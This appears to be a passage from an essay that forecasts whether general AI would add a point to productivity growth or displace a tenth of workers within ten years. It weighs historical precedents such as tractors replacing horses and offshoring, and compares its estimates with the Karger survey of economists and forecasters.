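Horse numbers fell by about 5% a year. If AI took over mental work at that pace, and mental work earned half of all wages, it would take over 2.5% of wages a year and add about 1.2 points. That is barely above the threshold, so the chance that the effect is large enough is two in three. If ChatGPT corresponds to the crude early tractors, the fall in human mental work starts between 2032 and 2042, which gives an even chance that the effect comes in time. If general AI corresponds to the Farmall tractor, the fall is already under way when general AI goes on sale, which gives a 100% chance. The average of the two is 75%, and multiplying it by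 the two-in-three chance that the effect is large enough gives a forecast of 50%.

The rise in world growth also gets a 50% chance. Davidson's 2021 estimates imply at least a 50% chance of explosive growth this century if human-level AI arrives, and Karger and colleagues report that the review *Explosive growth from AI automation* gives roughly the same odds for AI that can broadly replace human labour. The forecast here covers only ten years, which lowers the odds, but it requires one extra percentage point of growth rather than 30% growth, which raises them. It is hard to say which difference matters more, so the estimate stays at 50%.

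The reserve for "no precedent fits" rests on published projections of AI's own effects. For the next decade these vary enormously, from 0.12 to 3.5 points a year according to Haskel and Corrado. Several are close to one point:

- *Miracle or Myth*, a paper from the OECD, estimates 0.4 to 0.9 points.
- MS2Discovery's *Distinguished visiting speaker AI as an innovation*, the announcement of a talk by Haskel, gives as much as 1 point for the United States and about 0.3 for Europe.
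- *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) quotes Goldman Sachs's estimate of just under 1.5 points, over the ten years after most businesses adopt AI.

Most of these projections concern systems much weaker than general AI, so general AI should add more. But chip shortages, legal liability and customers who prefer a person would all slow it down. The reserve gets 60%.

### Will a tenth of workers have to change occupation?

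Nobody counted the workers displaced by steam, electricity or computing, but nothing in their histories suggests that any of them displaced a tenth of a country's workers within ten years. Based on these machines alone, I put the probability of displacement on that scale at 5%.

The calculation for imports gave job losses of 8% to 17% of workers. That range includes 10%, so imports get a probability of 55%. Offshoring gets 5% again, and the family averages 30%.

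If mental work shifted to AI at the pace at which horses disappeared, AI would be doing a fifth of it, or a tenth of all work, in a little over four years. The chance of that happening before 2040 is about 40% if ChatGPT corresponds to the crude tractors and close to 100% if general AI corresponds to the Farmall. The average is 70%, which the forecast halves to 35% because people, unlike horses, can take on new tasks within the same job.

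If growth exploded, nearly everyone would have to adjust, so a 50% chance of explosive growth and a 90% chance that they adjust in time multiply to 45%. The reserve gets 40%, lower than for productivity, because a firm can change what its employees do without changing their occupations.

### Combining the answers

The table shows three sets of weights, each with about a fifth held in reserve.

| Family | Adds a point | A tenth change occupation | Equal weights | Similarity weights | Updated weights |
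|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 14% | 5% | 20% | 16% | 26% |
| Cheaper labour | 20% | 30% | 20% | 32% | 14% |
| Engines replacing horses | 50% | 35% | 20% | 16% | 23% |
| Rise in world growth | 50% | 45% | 20% | 16% | 20% |
| No precedent fits | 60% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 17% |

The similarity weights double the share given to cheaper labour because, for work that people already do through a screen, general AI looks most like offshoring.

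The updated weights adjust equal weights using the survey in which nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms. That result was 90% likely if AI follows earlier machines, whose gains came late, and 80% likely if it follows the tractor, since horse numbers grew at first. It was 70% likely if AI follows the rise in world growth, 60% if it follows no precedent, and 50% if it follows cheaper labour, because imports cut jobs quickly.

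| Weights | Adds a point | A tenth change occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 39% | 31% |
| Similarity | 37% | 31% |
| Updated | 38% | 29% |

The choice of weights barely changes the forecast. For productivity, this is mainly because the precedents of machines and cheaper labour both give low figures, so moving weight between them has little effect. The executives' answers were also fairly likely under every family of precedents.

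### What moves the answer most

The next table changes one part of the productivity forecast at a time, starting from equal weights.

| Change | Chance of an extra point |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Use machines alone, with no reserve | 14% |
| Use machines, with a 20% reserve | 23% |
| Rise in world growth gives 12.5%, or 90% | 31%, or 47% |
| Reserve gives 20%, or 90% | 31%, or 45% |
| Horses give 33%, or 67% | 35%, or 42% |
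| Electricity gives 60%, closer to Aghion and Bunel's view | 42% |
| Count all seven precedents separately | 33% |
| Add ox ploughs as a fifth family, at 0% | 33% |
| Raise the reserve's weight to a third | 42% |
| Allow twenty years instead of ten | 52% |

The forecast depends most on which precedents are included. Using only steam, electricity and computing gives 14%, and no reasonable weighting of all the families comes close to that.

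The forecast also depends heavily on the deadline. Twenty years would be long enough for all of electricity's 5 to 15 years of reorganization and for computing's 24-year lag. The 52% forecast is based on 39% for machines, 67% for horses, 60% for the rise in world growth and 75% for the reserve, with cheaper labour left at 20%.

Of the single probabilities, the one for the rise in world growth has the widest effect. The low figure, 12.5%, is based on Ajeya Cotra's higher odds that human-level AI will arrive at all. The high figure would suit someone who expects robots to take over physical work soon after general AI takes over mental work.

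### The Karger survey

The worked forecast can be compared with a survey that Karger and colleagues published in March 2026. They recruited 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. Answering the questions took about eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

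Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts and ended up with 121. They had hoped to include Nobel laureates and other prominent economists, but only two of the 69 economists who took part came from that group. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so they reweighted the answers by experience and region.

On average, economists gave a 14% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Their median forecast for GDP growth in that scenario was 3.3% a year in the late 2020s and 3.5% in the late 2040s. Their 80% range for the late 2040s ran from 1.0% to 7.0%, so the typical economist thought growth might be lower than today even with such AI.

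The forecasts of output per hour relate more directly to the productivity question. The last two columns show each group's median forecast in the rapid scenario minus its median in the slow scenario, in which AI remains an assistant.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress | GDP growth, late 2040s, if rapid (80% range) | Extra growth in output per hour, late 2020s | Extra growth in output per hour, late 2040s |
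|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 3.5% (1.0% to 7.0%) | 1.2 points | 2.0 points |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 5.3% (2.3% to 9.3%) | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 4.0% (1.0% to 7.0%) | 1.6 points | 1.5 points |
| Public | 18.1% | 4.5% (2.5% to 7.1%) | 1.4 points | 2.1 points |

Every group's median forecasts imply that very capable AI would add more than one point. A straight line between the economists' median forecasts for the two dates gives about 1.5 points in the mid-2030s. A typical economist would therefore probably put the chance of an extra point above 50%, compared with 39% in the worked forecast.

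Part of the gap arises because the scenario includes robots that can do nearly all household and factory tasks, whereas general AI covers only mental work. If the forecaster allows for such robots by raising the figures for the rise in world growth and the reserve to 90% each, the worked forecast becomes 53%.

The economists were more cautious about jobs. They expected 55.0% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050 in the rapid scenario and 59.2% in the slow one, a difference of about 7% of workers. They also expected the combined share of office and industrial jobs to be about five percentage points lower in the rapid scenario than in their unconditional forecast. Together these give a net change of very roughly 12% of workers over twenty years, or 6% over ten. The ten-year figure would fall short of a tenth, but net changes don't count people who switch occupations within the same group,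 such as a paralegal who becomes an accountant.

### Do the economists' precedents fit?

Some of the economists who compared AI to electrification, cars or personal computers adjusted the comparison. One noted that the median manufacturer took fifty years to switch to electricity, but did not expect AI to take that long. Another expected AI to spread faster because most of its users need little new equipment.

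These precedents fit the slow scenario well but the rapid one much less. All three were machines that people had to operate, and none could help a manager reorganize the work. In the rapid scenario, AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. The car is a particularly odd choice because it belongs in two families. It was a machine that took decades to spread among buyers, and it was also part of what replaced horses.

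The precedents still make sense for obstacles outside the AI, such as slow regulators and the years it takes to build power stations, which some of the economists also mentioned. But they do little to justify one of the survey's most surprising answers. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses all paralegals, clerical workers and customer service agents, yet economists expected office and analytical jobs to make up 20% of the labour force in 2050, barely below the 20.4% in 2025. They expected the share of industrial jobs to fall much more, from 12.7% to 8%.

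Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on past data, which the survey displayed prominently beside each question. The economists' median forecasts for the rapid scenario, in which AI outperforms people at most work, all have precedents in American history. For example, GDP grew by about 4.1% a year from 1951 to 1973, faster than the economists' median forecast for that scenario.

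Disagreement about how fast AI will improve explains only 0.3% of the total variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI explains 16%, and most of the rest comes from each economist's own uncertainty.

### AI experts and superforecasters

The AI experts were only slightly more confident than the superforecasters that rapid progress would happen, but they expected it to have a much larger economic effect. They forecast GDP growth of 5.3% a year in the late 2040s, compared with the superforecasters' 4.0%, and thought rapid progress would add almost twice as much to productivity growth.

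Superforecasters cited historical growth trends more often than any other reason for their GDP forecasts, and relied on them more than any other group did. This is an outside view, but the trends come from an economy in which people did the work. Even so, the superforecasters gave more weight than economists to growth above 10% in the rapid scenario, so starting from a base rate didn't stop them from allowing for extreme outcomes.

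The AI experts may know more about what the systems will be able to do, but the rapid scenario already specifies that. They have less of an advantage in predicting how an economy would respond, and some work for companies that gain when people expect AI to have large effects. Neither group has a record of forecasting events like this one, so an even average of their GDP forecasts, about 4.7%, is as defensible as either group's forecast.

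### From a conditional forecast to an unconditional one

The worked forecast assumes that general AI goes on sale in 2030. If the chance of that is roughly 14%, the economists' figure, then the chance that general AI both arrives by 2030 and adds a point by 2040 is 0.14 × 39%, or about 5%.

The 14% is probably too low by now. In February 2026, a separate panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, answered a shorter version of the same survey. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the median in the main survey. Using that figure would raise the 5% to about 8%. The panel's forecasts of growth under rapid progress were close to those in the main survey. Economists' views on when very capable AI will arrive may therefore be changing faster than their views on its economic effects.
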